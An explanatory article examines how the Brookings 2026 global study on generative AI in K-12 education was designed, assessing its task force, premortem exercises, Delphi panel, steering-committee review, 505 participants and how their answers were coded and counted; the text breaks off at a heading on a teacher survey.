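# How the Brookings 2026 global study on AI in K-12 education was designed

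## The study, the people who ran it and the questions they asked

*A New Direction for Students in an AI World: Prosper, Prepare, Protect* is a 164-page report on how generative AI affects children's learning and development. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, code or video on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, which the company OpenAI released in November 2022. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, DC, published the report on 14 January 2026 through its Center for Universal Education, a research group on schooling. The education blogger fitzyhistory (2026) wrote in *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools* that it may be the most comprehensive report so far on AI in K-12 education, the American term for schooling from kindergarten to the end of secondary school.

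The report's web page, Brookings' *A new direction for students in an AI world*, gives the main finding that, at the technology's present stage, "the risks of utilizing generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits". "Overshadow" doesn't specify by how much, and the wording varies between publications. A March brief of recommendations, Brookings' *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* (2026), uses "potential risks" instead of "risks". The official Chinese summary, Brookings' *AI 浪潮下的学生发展新方向* (2026), is worded more strongly, roughly that the harm clearly exceeds the good. Rebecca Winthrop, who led the work, said in a webinar, AI for Education's *Best Practices for Building AI Awareness in Young Learners*, that the risks overshadow the benefits "if we do nothing different". On that reading, the finding is mostly a forecast about a course that people can still change,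 although Brookings also describes damage that AI has already caused. The report's 12 recommendations for changing course are grouped under the three verbs in its subtitle.

Mary Burns, Winthrop, Natasha Luther, Emma Venetis and Rida Karim wrote the report. Winthrop directs the Center for Universal Education and co-wrote *The Disengaged Teen*, a book on why students lose interest in school, with Jenny Anderson. The study also uses the book's term "passenger mode", for students who put in the least possible effort, in its account of cognitive risks. Karim was a first-year student at the University of Virginia when the report came out, and so was much closer in age to the children it concerns than most people who write policy reports.

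### The task force

Brookings set up the Global Task Force on AI in Education in September 2024, during the UN General Assembly in New York. A Brookings commentary published the following month, *The world needs a ‘premortem’ on generative AI* (2024), compared AI with the iPhone. In 2007 people were too excited about the iPhone to heed most of the early worries about distraction, and its effects on pupils' attention and well-being became clear only over time. Rather than wait five or ten years to learn how AI affects pupils, Brookings would run a premortem, an exercise in which a group imagines that a project has already failed, lists the causes, and works back to what people can do now.

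Other participants also had social media in mind. On the day of publication, Punya Mishra, an education scholar on the task force, recalled a similar mistake in *An AI Premortem*. Mishra (2026) admitted to having once promoted social media in classrooms without considering polarisation or children's mental health. People who remember such a mistake are well placed to look for risks, but less well placed to compare them with benefits. Still, the task force's official goal was to help ensure that schools could harness generative AI "to transform education for the better".

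Brookings describes the members as education leaders and AI experts from government, multilateral institutions, civil society, teacher organisations, philanthropy and business, along with grassroots networks of students and families. The task force's web page does not name them. Besides Mishra, one member named elsewhere is Isabelle Hau, executive director of the Stanford Accelerator for Learning. Learning & the Brain's speaker biography, *Isabelle C. Hau, MBA Profile*, lists the task force among her board, advisory and expert roles, along with Khan Academy Kids, Wonderschool and the investment firm Reach Capital.

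Members from business know how the products work and where developers are taking them, but they may also have a stake in what schools buy. The headline verdict is some evidence that industry did not soften the findings. Still, business interests could have influenced the study more subtly. Brookings expects harm from AI tools built for the general public, which have few safeguards and may be inaccurate, and benefit from tools built for children's learning, which have accurate content and protections. A company that sells educational software, or an investor in one, could have little reason to object to that distinction. The distinction may well be correct, and nothing in Brookings' own accounts suggests that any member pressed for it. But readers cannot compare members' interests with the findings when members are described only by kind.

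Some of the project's advisers also supplied material for it. *A New Direction for Students in an AI World*, a set of slides on the study by Burns, Winthrop and colleagues, quotes a member of the steering committee on how children use AI. The same committee commented on the draft report. In the webinar, Winthrop presented an experiment by Mishra, a member of the task force, and colleagues as evidence of bias. The researchers asked ChatGPT for feedback on the same student essay twice, changing only whether the student liked rap or classical music. The classical listener received feedback about a full grade level more advanced. The roles of adviser, source and reviewer therefore overlapped, though think tanks often work this way and Mishra's place on the task force doesn't make the experiment any weaker.

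The published timeline lists no review of the draft other than the steering committee's comments. An outside assessment by William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, came two months after publication. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), Penuel saw the breadth of perspectives and research as the report's strength, but objected that the authors had not systematically weighed their evidence by quality or type.

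It is also a little unclear who endorses the verdict. On the task force's page, Brookings attributes it to the task force as a whole. But in a standard notice on its publications, including on this report's page, Brookings says each one represents "the sole views of its author(s)". Membership of the task force is therefore weak evidence that a person, or that person's employer, endorsed every conclusion. The notice mentions only "a diverse array of funders" for Brookings as a whole. Neither web page shows who paid for this study or whether technology companies contributed.

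### From launch to publication

Brookings has published two timelines, which mostly fill each other's gaps.

| Stage | Burns and colleagues (slides) | Brookings (task force page) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch of the task force | September 2024 | September 2024 |
| Start of the premortem exercises | December 2024 | – |
| Interviews, focus groups, consultations | January to September 2025 | January to October 2025 |
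| Delphi panels | June to August 2025 | – |
| Analysis and key findings | – | June to September 2025 |
| Steering committee comments on the draft | September 2025 | – |
| Drafting of the final report | – | October to December 2025 |
| Publication | January 2026 | 14 January 2026 |

The accounts differ by a month on when the fieldwork ended, which could be due to rounding. But if October is right, the last conversations took place after the main analysis had ended and the steering committee had seen a draft with recommendations. Either way, the analysis began in June, with months of interviews still to go. This overlap lets researchers follow up on what they are hearing, but it can also make them more likely to hear the same things in later interviews.

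The stated length of the project also varies. The 2024 commentary announced a two-year initiative, the task force page gives 18 months, and the report's page describes a "yearlong" study. The project took about 16 months from launch to publication. More importantly, the participants were describing the AI tools of 2025 and earlier, and Brookings concedes that new developments would make some of the information outdated by publication.

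### The questions and the scope

The task force began with two questions. In October 2024, Brookings described them as what risks generative AI might pose to children's education, learning and development "from early childhood through secondary school", and what people could do differently today, knowing those risks, to make use of the opportunities. The final version also has two questions, which ask what the potential risks are to the education of children and youth, and what people can begin to do now to prevent those risks while getting the most from the benefits. Burns and colleagues list three in their slides because they split the second question into one on reducing risks and one on harnessing benefits, but the substance hardly changes.

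None of these questions asks whether the risks are greater than the benefits. They ask what the risks are but treat benefits only as something to harness, without asking how large they are or how good the evidence for them is. The authors raise the comparison through a looser question when they talk about the study. *AI's future for students is in our hands*, a Brookings commentary on the findings, phrases it as "Are we on the right track?" and presents the report as the start of a conversation. In Winthrop, Swisher and Karim (2026), *Do AI's risks outweigh the benefits for students and schools?*, a podcast with the technology journalist Kara Swisher, Winthrop similarly describes the report as an assessment of the risks, the benefits and where things are heading. The report's best-known sentence therefore answers a question that is not on its formal list. The formal questions favor finding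 harms, which is reasonable in a premortem but makes them less suited to comparing harms with benefits.

The study covers how school-aged children and youth under 18 use generative AI, both in class and outside school. The inclusion of use outside school affects the meaning of the verdict more than anything else in the scope. One secondary student told the researchers that the school had banned ChatGPT but that students photographed their homework for Snapchat's AI or Meta AI. A steering committee member made the same point from the school's side, saying, "Our students are not regularly accessing AI, but our kids are." In the podcast, Winthrop traced the risks to "wild west" use, often out of school, with a child alone in front of a chatbot and no adult who knows what is in it. The finding therefore covers more than software that a school has chosen and a teacher supervises, and much of the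 harm that worries the researchers happens outside that setting.

Burns and colleagues sort the technology into seven kinds:

- productivity and planning tools for teachers
- adaptive and learning systems for students
- general-purpose chatbots
- assistive technologies with added AI, for example for students with disabilities
- institutional and administrative systems
- specialised tools for particular academic subjects or fields
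- companion platforms, where the chatbot plays a friend or partner

The seven categories cover a wide range for a single verdict. A lesson planner that children never see has little in common with an AI companion that a 14-year-old talks to at night. Some of the categories also stretch the definition of generative AI. Adaptive systems can adjust exercises to a student without generating anything new, and Brookings noted at the outset that intelligent tutoring systems had used elements of AI for years before ChatGPT. A benefit found with an older tutoring system may not be a benefit of generative AI, so it helps to check which category each piece of evidence concerns.

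### Three premises

Before presenting their findings, the researchers set out three premises that they say shaped their conclusions. The first is that children learn by developing their cognitive, social and emotional capacities together. According to Brookings, these capacities support one another: language and executive function (the mental skills behind planning and self-control) underlie social interaction, control of one's emotions affects attention and persistence, and relationships give a child motivation and a sense that the work means something. AVID Open Access' *Brookings AI Study Part I Bending the Arc of AI in Education* quotes the English wording as "Children's learning is fueled by social relationships". The study covers AI companions because, if friendships feed learning, software that changes friendships is relevant to education even when nobody uses it for schoolwork.

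The second premise is that schools serve several purposes. Children learn academic subjects, but they also learn to see another person's point of view, cooperate and settle differences, and they prepare for work and civic life. Schools also provide safety, routine and care, which allows parents to hold jobs. The study cites 2015 Brookings work by Winthrop and Eileen McGivney for this. Under this premise, a tool that raised test scores but reduced the time children spend with one another could still count as a loss.

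The third premise is that technology does not improve education by itself. Brookings rejects the common view that adopting a new tool is progress in itself and that schools without it fall behind. It cites a 2024 working paper by Ronak Jain and Samuel Stemper on the spread of 3G mobile internet between 2000 and 2018. Among 2.5 million 15-year-olds in 82 countries, the arrival of 3G lowered scores in mathematics, reading and science and weakened students' social ties and sense of belonging. Brookings concludes that technology helps most as part of a well-planned strategy. Such a strategy requires developers to build on the science of learning, schools and families to work together, and tools to strengthen students' own effort and their relationships with teachers.

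All three premises have research behind them, and none of them implies that AI harms children. But together they make a negative conclusion slightly more likely. The first two widen the range of effects that can count as harm or benefit, and the third lowers the expectation of benefit before any evidence about AI is considered. The 3G result is also evidence by analogy, because a phone connection that delivers games and social media differs from a tutoring program, though perhaps not so much from a chatbot on the same phone.

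### The sources of evidence

The researchers drew on four sources. In premortem exercises, participants imagined that AI had failed students and worked out why. In interviews, focus groups and consultations, the researchers heard from 505 students, teachers, parents, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries. They reviewed more than 400 articles and studies. They also ran a Delphi panel, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers in between. Brookings says the study concentrates on the first-hand experience of children and the adults around them because the field is young and rigorous research that follows students over a long period is still scarce.

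## The premortem exercise and the Delphi panel

Brookings uses "premortem" both for the whole study, including the interviews and literature review, and for a group exercise that the task force began in December 2024, before the interviews. The exercise is a way to identify what could go wrong, and a Delphi panel can estimate how likely each problem is, so in principle the two methods complement each other.

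### How the exercise works

A commentary on the method, Brookings' *Imagining failure to attain success*, gives the opening premise as "It's (2035). Our innovation, product, or project has failed. Why?" The group then goes through four steps:

1. Members brainstorm possible causes of the failure.
2. They discuss how and why each cause might come about.
3. They sort the causes into categories.
4. They work back to the present, pick out the most critical risks and decide what people can start doing about them now.

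For example, a group might imagine that by 2035 most school-leavers cannot write an argument without help. Its members might attribute this to students leaving their homework to chatbots for years, group that cause with similar ones under cognitive harm, and conclude that teachers should move more writing into class now.

If people are asked whether AI might harm students, they can answer that it probably won't. Putting the harm in the past tense makes them explain how it happened. Brookings points out that this makes it harder to dismiss a worry with "that could never happen". It expects the exercise to reduce overconfidence and make it easier for people to voice doubts in front of enthusiastic colleagues.

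Neither Brookings' summary nor its slides give the number of exercises, the people who took part or the causes they listed. Readers can't tell from these documents which of the study's risks came from the exercises and which came from interviews or published research.

### From project teams to school systems

Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how experts make decisions, popularized the premortem in a 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article. Collins describes Klein's procedure in *The premortem*. The leader briefs a team on its plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each member privately writes down every reason they can think of, especially those they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or office politics. The members then take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until every reason has been listed. The manager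 uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Klein gives the example of a team developing algorithms for military planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had been silent until then pointed out that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers had a shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention, and using it helped the project succeed. The exercise worked because people in the room already knew about the flaw and the remedy.

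Brookings applied the method to AI in education, which has no single plan or manager. Klein's team had a plan, a manager who could change it and a failure that everyone would recognise. In education, "failure" could mean different things. Brookings writes about how AI might "fail to meet its promises" and how it might harm children's development. An unused tutoring program fails to deliver the promised benefits without harming anyone, while a popular homework chatbot might do what its maker promised and still leave students worse off.

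The time horizon is also unusually long. The Open University's *The pre-mortem mindset* suggests imagining a failure twelve months away, and the template in *Premortem*, from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, uses two years. Brookings' premise is set about ten years ahead. Many of the AI products that children will use in 2035 don't exist yet, so nobody can know their flaws as the quiet team member knew about the laptops. Brookings acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that people fill gaps in their understanding with past experience and so assume that future problems will resemble past ones. The project's frequent comparisons with social media could be an example, although the resemblance may be real for chatbots designed to hold a child's attention.

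Brookings' description also leaves out the step in which people write privately before anyone speaks. If the sessions began with open brainstorming, a few confident speakers could have set the direction of the list. Writing privately also lets junior people raise problems their seniors would rather not discuss, which matters in a group that mixes officials, funders, companies and students.

### How well premortems work

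Klein's article cited one study, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Collins, they found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not judge their quality. Klein described the result as a 30% increase in the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes", which is a much stronger claim, because the extra reasons could be wrong.

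Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, tested how the premortem and other ways of examining a plan affect people's confidence in it. Collins reports that 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for H1N1 influenza under five conditions. Imagining that the plan had already failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or listing only cons. The students who listed only cons were also thinking only about problems, so the extra fall in confidence seems to come from treating failure as certain. When the students went on to think of solutions, confidence rose most in the premortem group.

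Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident to begin with. The experiment measured how the students felt about the plan, not how it would have turned out, so it can't show which group was closer to the truth. Klein also invented the method he was testing, which is common in psychology but still a reason to want independent results.

A 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff offers better evidence on the quality of the risks people find. According to Collins, the researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either ordinary brainstorming or the premortem. Every team received the same scenario, a plan to add a proximity fuse, which sets off an explosive near its target, to a torpedo that previously had only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

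A panel of senior faculty members then scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. A risk counted as a "quality" risk if it scored above 70 for both creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. The scenario came from a real project, so the panel could also check the teams' lists against serious problems that the original planners had missed. The premortem teams were also better at finding these problems.

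This check against history makes the experiment more convincing than a count of ideas. But it covers one engineering project, and the scoring, as Collins describes it, had no penalty for false alarms. A team could name ten plausible dangers that never materialised and still do well. That makes sense for protecting a torpedo programme, since checking an unnecessary worry takes little effort, but it is less useful for estimating how many of the listed dangers to expect.

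These experiments give Brookings a reasonable case for using the method to widen its search for risks. None of them tracked a list of predictions to see what share came true, and none involved anything like children in 50 countries using a technology over a decade. The Open University's article suggests that a premortem is often most valuable for encouraging "thoughtful challenge" rather than for predicting specific failures.

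### Whether the premortem tilts the study towards risk

A premortem produces a list of ways to fail, but not their probabilities or a matching list of ways to succeed. Some versions add one or the other. The Uncertainty Project, a website on decision-making, includes an optional step in which the team estimates the probability of each bad outcome, possibly with a small Delphi exercise. Farnam Street, a blog on the same subject, describes a version in which one group imagines "an unmitigated disaster" and another imagines "a roaring success", and the team then uses both sets of reasons.

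Brookings' description includes neither addition. Its groups do choose the most critical risks, but a risk can be critical because it is likely or because it would do severe harm. Ranking the risks against one another also does not show where the benefits would rank.

Tim Koller and Dan Lovallo, who write about corporate strategy, say that teams usually hold premortems after deciding to go ahead with a project, to reduce its risks rather than to reconsider it. This fits Brookings' formal question about what people can do now. It fits the headline verdict that risks overshadow benefits less well, because that verdict is much closer to the kind of question organisations settle before a premortem.

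Psychological research gives some reason to worry about a tilt. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* reports three experiments in which people who learned that an event had occurred came to see it as relatively inevitable, an effect Fischhoff called "creeping determinism". Participants in a premortem know that the failure is imaginary, so the effect may be weaker or absent. But explaining in detail how AI ruined education by 2035 could still make that future seem more likely than it is. The lockdown experiment points the same way, since imagining failure lowered confidence more than thinking about problems did.

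Brookings defends the premortem mainly on the grounds that educators tend to see new tools in terms of possibility and that "techno-optimism" makes criticism socially awkward, so an exercise that begins with failure restores some balance. This is a good argument if the participants were too optimistic, but Brookings gives no measurement of their views beforehand. In its own launch commentary, Brookings observed that public discussion of phones had already turned overwhelmingly to their harms. An expert who joins a project about what AI could do to children may not need much help to imagine failure. In a group of such experts, it might instead be awkward to say that a particular fear is exaggerated, and a premortem offers no obvious moment to say it.

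The premortem exercise was only one part of the study. The researchers also collected evidence of benefits, and Brookings' slides list six kinds of benefit beside six kinds of risk. One teacher called AI "my favorite colleague". Another was "kind of blown away" by an assessment tool that marked an exam and then showed the student which areas needed more work. Including this evidence suggests that the study wasn't looking only for failures, though the equal number of categories doesn't show that the researchers searched equally hard for benefits and risks.

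Brookings was also open about its purpose. It put risks first in its questions from the launch onwards, and it has said that premortems are no "silver bullet" and that its own would "by no means be the definitive statement" on AI in education. This rules out the suspicion that the researchers began with a neutral comparison and changed the design to get a more negative answer. It also lets readers adjust for a tilt towards risks, although they can't tell how much to adjust.

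The objection therefore does little to weaken the list of risks. A risk first thought of in a premortem can be as real as any other, and other researchers can test it. The objection matters more for the comparison, because a method that encourages people to search harder on one side will tend to make that side look heavier. ProFuturo's *Learning in the Age of Cognitive Delegation*, an article from an education programme of two Spanish foundations, describes the Brookings methodology as a way to map possible trajectories, not to measure immediate impact. That seems the right reading of the premortem. But the notes to Brookings' slides go further and describe the study as asking what AI "is likely to do" without deliberate intervention. A claim about likelihood needs other support, and the Delphi panel was the most natural source of it among the study's methods.

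### How a Delphi panel works

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts on military questions for which little hard data existed. They wanted a group's knowledge without the usual problems of a meeting, where senior people dominate and others are reluctant to change their minds in public.

Between the anonymous rounds, the researchers summarise the answers, for example as a median and a range, often with the reasons people gave. Someone who gave a very high estimate can lower it after reading a good counterargument, or keep it and explain why. The researchers repeat the process for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much.

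Many Delphi studies also set a consensus threshold. The researchers might decide that the panel agrees on a risk if at least 75% of its members rate it as severe. They need to choose this figure before they see the answers, because otherwise they could pick whichever cut-off produces the agreement they wanted.

Even a well-run Delphi panel measures what experts believe, and experts can agree and still be wrong. Some move towards the middle because a colleague has persuaded them, others because they dislike disagreeing with the group, so it helps to publish each round's reasons and spread of answers along with the final result.

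### What Brookings' panel did

According to Brookings' slides, 21 education leaders and AI specialists took part in the exercise between June and August 2025. The slides refer to "Delphi panels", while the report's web page and summary mention only one panel. If Brookings did divide the 21 people, each group was small. Neither the summary nor the slides give the questions, the number of rounds, a rule for agreement or the split between educators and AI specialists. They also don't report the panel's results separately from those of the other sources.

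Other descriptions offer hints, but the hints don't agree very well:

- AVID Open Access, an American provider of teaching resources, writes that the researchers "pulled this all together" with the panel, and explains Delphi as anonymous surveys that lead to a consensus. The explanation reads like a general definition of the method. The panel also finished in August 2025, while interviews continued for at least another month, so it can't have drawn together all the evidence.
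- The page for a podcast interview with Winthrop, BOLD's *Guest Podcast*, refers to a "forecasting panel". This would suggest that members made predictions, perhaps with probabilities.
- The official Chinese summary from Brookings uses a word for the panel's opinions, 研讨, that normally means discussion or deliberation. An open discussion would be a departure from the anonymity that defines Delphi, though the word may just be the translator's choice.

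Delphi studies often use panels of about 21 people, because researchers choose members for their knowledge and do not try to estimate what all experts think. But each member of a panel this size accounts for almost five percentage points, so a 75% threshold would require 16 people, and one person changing their mind could decide whether the panel "agreed".

The missing questions matter much more. If the members rated both risks and benefits on one scale, their answers would be direct evidence for the verdict. If they rated only risks, their answers could help to rank the risks but not to compare them with the benefits. If they commented on possible recommendations, their answers would have little to do with the verdict. The published summary doesn't show which of these the panel did, so the mention of "a Delphi panel" supports the verdict less than it may seem to.

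A larger study from the same year shows how much more a Delphi panel can supply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study conducted in late 2025 with 272 international experts. They rated 24 risks from AI on probability and severity, which groups were most vulnerable, and who was most responsible for dealing with each risk. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030. That figure is debatable, but unlike "overshadow", it has a threshold and a date, so people can say what would count against it.

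That study covers AI in general, not children's education, although MIT's project page, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists overreliance, one of Brookings' central worries, among the emerging risks. The study also concentrates on risks, and even a Delphi study with 272 members and published ratings could not show that risks exceed benefits unless its experts also assessed benefits.

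### The steering committee's review

The steering committee commented on the draft in September 2025. The notes to Brookings' slides describe these comments as "structured feedback" but do not explain how the feedback was structured or name the committee's members.

Committee members read draft conclusions, whereas Delphi panel members answer questions separately and their answers become part of the evidence. The committee can catch errors, object to the emphasis or point out recommendations that no ministry could carry out. Its members are less likely to ask whether the whole argument should have reached different conclusions, because the draft already shapes how they think about it. Without anonymity, they may also soften their criticism of colleagues.

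A steering committee helps to guide a project and shares some responsibility for its success, so it also can't replace outside peer review. A journal editor normally chooses reviewers who had no part in the research, and can reject the paper if their objections are serious enough. At least one member of this committee was also a source for the study. On the day of publication, Mishra, who served on the wider task force, praised its members for their "rigor and intellectual honesty." The praise may well be deserved, but it is a contributor's opinion of a joint project.

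The committee's review had practical advantages because its members knew the project well and the authors still had three months of drafting left, enough time for substantial changes. Neither the summary nor the slides record what the committee objected to or what the authors changed in response.

Penuel's outside assessment came too late to affect the text. According to the National Education Policy Center, Penuel found the report useful for anticipating possible benefits and harms, which is roughly what a premortem is good for. But Penuel thought the authors were reluctant to assess decisively whether future benefits could outweigh current risks. An outside reviewer who raised this in September could have pressed them to make that judgment while the report was still a draft.

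## The 505 participants: who they were and how their answers were counted

Most of the study's first-hand evidence comes from its 505 participants. In its slides, Brookings breaks the number down by format and adds the Delphi panel:

| Format | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Students, parents and educators | "over 226" |
| Focus groups | Experts | 71 |
| Consultations | "Stakeholders" | 232 |
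| Delphi panel | Education leaders and AI specialists | 21 |

### Why the parts exceed the total

The counts for the interviews, focus groups and consultations add up to 529, which is 24 more than the stated total of 505. Adding the Delphi panel brings the sum to 550, which is 45 more. The first comparison is probably the relevant one, because in its official summary Brookings uses 505 for the interviews, focus groups and consultations and mentions the panel separately.

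Some people may have taken part in more than one format. If 24 experts each joined a focus group and later a consultation, for example, 505 people would account for 529 attendances. Such overlap would be unsurprising, since some of the project's advisers were also its sources, but Brookings doesn't mention any. The explanation also fits badly with the slides, which call the 505 "participations", a term that should count a person twice if they came twice. The presenter's notes to the same slide, however, refer to "over 500 participants". Alternatively, Brookings may have updated the parts and the total at different times.

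The gap is less than 5% and changes none of the findings, but it means 505 may not be the exact number of different people who took part.

### Who the participants were

One slide, on the risks that participants identified, lists 117 teachers, 72 experts, 68 students and "41.2" parents. The ".2" is probably a full stop followed by a footnote number, which would make it 41 parents. The teachers, students and parents then add up to 226, the number of people interviewed, and the 72 experts are one more than the 71 people in the focus groups. So the slide almost certainly covers the interviews and focus groups but not the 232 people whom Brookings consulted.

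The 68 students made up about 13% of the 505 participants and the 41 parents about 8%, although Brookings lists students first among the participants. More students may have been among the people consulted, since the task force included student and family networks. However, Brookings' commentary on the findings says the interviews were with educators, parents and students, and the consultations were with education leaders and technologists. Brookings' task force page also lists funders, researchers and technology developers among those who took part.

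If the consultations were mostly with specialists and leaders, these groups account for more than half of the 529 participations. This is slightly surprising in a study meant to focus on first-hand experience, because an official who runs a school system sees how children use AI less directly than a teacher or a parent does.

According to Brookings' own breakdown, fewer than half of the participations were interviews. However, the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns about the social effects of technology, refers to "more than 500 interviews" in *About AI and Kids* (2026).

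### What each format draws out

In an interview, the researcher can follow up. If a student mentions using a chatbot for an essay, the researcher can ask which part, what the student tried first and what happened when the teacher read it. Students may also admit things in private that they wouldn't tell a class. But a student talking to an adult from a research institute about AI and learning can probably guess that "it helps me avoid thinking" is a more interesting answer than "I don't use it much".

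In a focus group, people respond to one another. This is useful with experts because a specialist in child development can challenge a software developer's claim, and the researchers learn where the two disagree and why. But the answers are not independent, because the first speaker can set the topic for the rest.

"Consultation" is the vaguest of the three terms and covers the most people. Organisations often use it for meetings where they present plans or early findings and ask for reactions. The task force page gives some support for this reading, since it describes the task force as "sharing insights for feedback along the way". People in such meetings can correct mistakes and point out practical obstacles, but they may speak for a ministry or company more than for themselves. Their agreement is weaker evidence than an interviewee's unprompted answer, because they may already have heard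 what the researchers think. Brookings doesn't explain how much of the consulting took this form in its summary or slides.

### Recruitment, countries and languages

In the summary, the slides and the report's web page, Brookings does not explain how it found its participants. Its Center for Universal Education works with partners in more than 70 countries, so it probably recruited through them, but Brookings doesn't confirm this. Families whom an education charity can easily reach may differ from other families, for example by being more involved in their children's schooling. People who agree to talk about AI may also have stronger opinions about it than people who decline. Those people could be enthusiastic teachers as easily as worried parents, so we can't tell from this which way the sample leans.

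The sample is best described as purposive, meaning that researchers choose participants for the information they can provide rather than at random. This is normal in exploratory research, and other organisations are open about it. CRPE, an American education research centre, explains in its *Gap Analysis Brief 2026* (2026) that it found participants by snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others, and that it wanted a wide range of perspectives rather than a statistically representative sample. A similarly brief explanation in Brookings' summary would have shown readers how to interpret its percentages.

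These documents also don't list the 50 countries. The slides include a table of children's AI use in seven countries, including Argentina and the United States, but those figures come from other organisations' surveys and don't show where the study's participants lived.

If the 505 participants were spread evenly across the 50 countries, there would be about ten per country, counting students, parents, teachers and experts together. By comparison, UNICEF (2026) surveyed about 1,000 internet-using children in each of ten countries. The real spread was probably uneven. If 200 participants were American, the other 49 countries would have about six each. Only 41 parents were interviewed, so at least nine countries had no parent among the interviewees. The study therefore can't compare countries or show that parents in most of them share a given worry.

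Brookings also doesn't list the interview languages. These matter because, in many countries, a student who can give an interview in English is likely to come from a richer or more urban family than one who can't. Brookings warns that AI could widen linguistic and cultural divides, and English-language interviews would tend to miss the students those divides disadvantage. If interpreters were present, the study would have reached more of these students, but a translated answer can lose the distinction between, say, finding AI useful and depending on it.

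The slides also don't give the ages of the 68 students, which matters because the study covers everyone under 18. A 17-year-old who asks a chatbot to improve an essay has a very different experience of AI from a seven-year-old who talks to an AI toy, and is much easier to interview.

### How answers become numbers

To count open-ended answers, researchers first have to code them, which means sorting them into categories. A coder reads a transcript, marks each passage that mentions a risk and assigns it to a category. Brookings' slides use six categories of risk:

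- cognitive development
- social and emotional development
- trust
- safety
- dependence
- inequality

These categories overlap. One teacher told the researchers, "We are not using our brains to think", and added, "We are completely addicted." Brookings uses the quotation to illustrate dependence, but the first half is about thinking, and a student's similar remark, "You don't need to (use) your brain", appears under cognitive development. Careful coders could put the teacher's answer in different categories or count it in both. With only 68 students, moving a handful of answers like this one would change the result by several percentage points.

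Some categories are also broader than others. The safety category includes data breaches, sexualised content, harassment, bias, surveillance, digital repression and school systems unprepared for AI. A parent who worries about strangers and an expert who worries about government monitoring would both count towards the same total. The cognitive development category is also broad, covering disengagement and declines in reading, writing, knowledge and creativity. A broad category will usually attract more answers than a narrow one, so the ranking of risks partly depends on how the researchers drew the categories.

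Researchers often check coding by having two people code the same answers separately and reporting how often they agree. The summary and the slides don't include this figure or the rules the coders followed.

### Which risks each group named

The best-known numbers from the participants compare how the four groups saw the risks. fitzyhistory gives these percentages from the full report, which can be set beside the group sizes from Brookings' slides:

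| Group | Size | Harm to thinking | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68 | 65% | – |
| Parents | 41 | 46% | 3% |
| Teachers | 117 | 44% | 6% |
| Experts | 72 | 18% | 27% |

The students' figure is striking because adults often assume that children don't notice what AI is doing to them. fitzyhistory concludes that students know they are taking shortcuts and that "students are the experts" on what AI does to learning. The first claim seems reasonable for the students in the study, but the second goes too far. A student can notice that homework now takes less effort, but can't easily tell how much less they will know in a year. Some may also have been repeating warnings from their teachers.

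Experts may have worried about harm to thinking more than their low figure for it suggests. fitzyhistory treats the percentages as each group's choice of its primary risk. If that's correct, an expert who chose safety may have considered harm to thinking almost as serious. The 3% would be the share of parents who put safety first, and nearly all of the parents could still have worried about it.

The experts are also hard to compare with the other participants because they seem to have answered in focus groups, while the students, parents and teachers were interviewed. Part of the gap could therefore come from the format. A group discussion of data privacy could produce a dozen answers about safety from people who would have named something else if interviewed alone. Experts probably do think more about safety than parents do, since much of what companies do with children's data is invisible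 at home, but the figure doesn't show how much of the gap comes from expertise and how much from the group setting.

### Whether the percentages count people or answers

Whether 65% refers to students or to their answers makes a considerable difference. Suppose the 68 students mentioned 120 risks and the coders classed 78 of these answers, or 65%, as harm to thinking. The 78 answers might have come from 60 students (88% of the group) or from 35 students who raised the subject repeatedly (51%).

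The group sizes are counts of people, because three of them add up to the number of interviewees. The percentages could be shares of people or shares of responses, and the slide's title, "Risks identified by study participants", fits either reading. fitzyhistory writes that 65% of students identified harm to thinking as the primary risk, which would make the figure a share of people. However, *About AI and Kids* describes the same harm as "appearing in 65% of student responses".

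If the percentages counted people, each should match a whole number of people in its group once rounded. Most do. For example, 44 of 68 students is 64.7%, which rounds to 65%, and 13 of 72 experts is 18%. But the 3% figure for parents doesn't match, since one of 41 parents is 2.4% and two are 4.9%. Nor does the 27% figure for experts, since 19 of 72 is 26.4% and 20 is 27.8%.

So the percentages can't all be shares of the people in the stated groups. Brookings most likely counted coded answers instead, given the wording about "responses" and the mismatch in the arithmetic, but this isn't certain. A few participants may have skipped the question, and all the expert and parent percentages would work with 71 experts and 39 parents. The researchers may also have adjusted the figures slightly to make each group's total 100%. It is therefore safer to say that 65% of the students' answers concerned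 harm to thinking than that 65% of the students held that view.

### The count of harms and benefits

The education trade press has also reported that 56% of responses named harms and 44% named benefits. Brookings doesn't give these figures in its summary, in its slides or on the report's web page, so it's unclear what the question was, how many responses there were and which groups gave them.

A count of responses is weak evidence of how many people were mostly worried. For example, if six of nine participants each named two benefits and one harm, and the other three each named three harms and no benefits, the group would have named 15 harms (56%) and 12 benefits (44%). Harms would be the majority of responses even though two thirds of the participants named more benefits than harms.

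The result would also depend on whether the interviewers asked about harms and benefits equally, which they have little reason to do in a premortem. Each answer counts once, so a teacher's mild annoyance with a lesson planner counts as much as a child's attachment to a chatbot.

### The survey of 303 teachers

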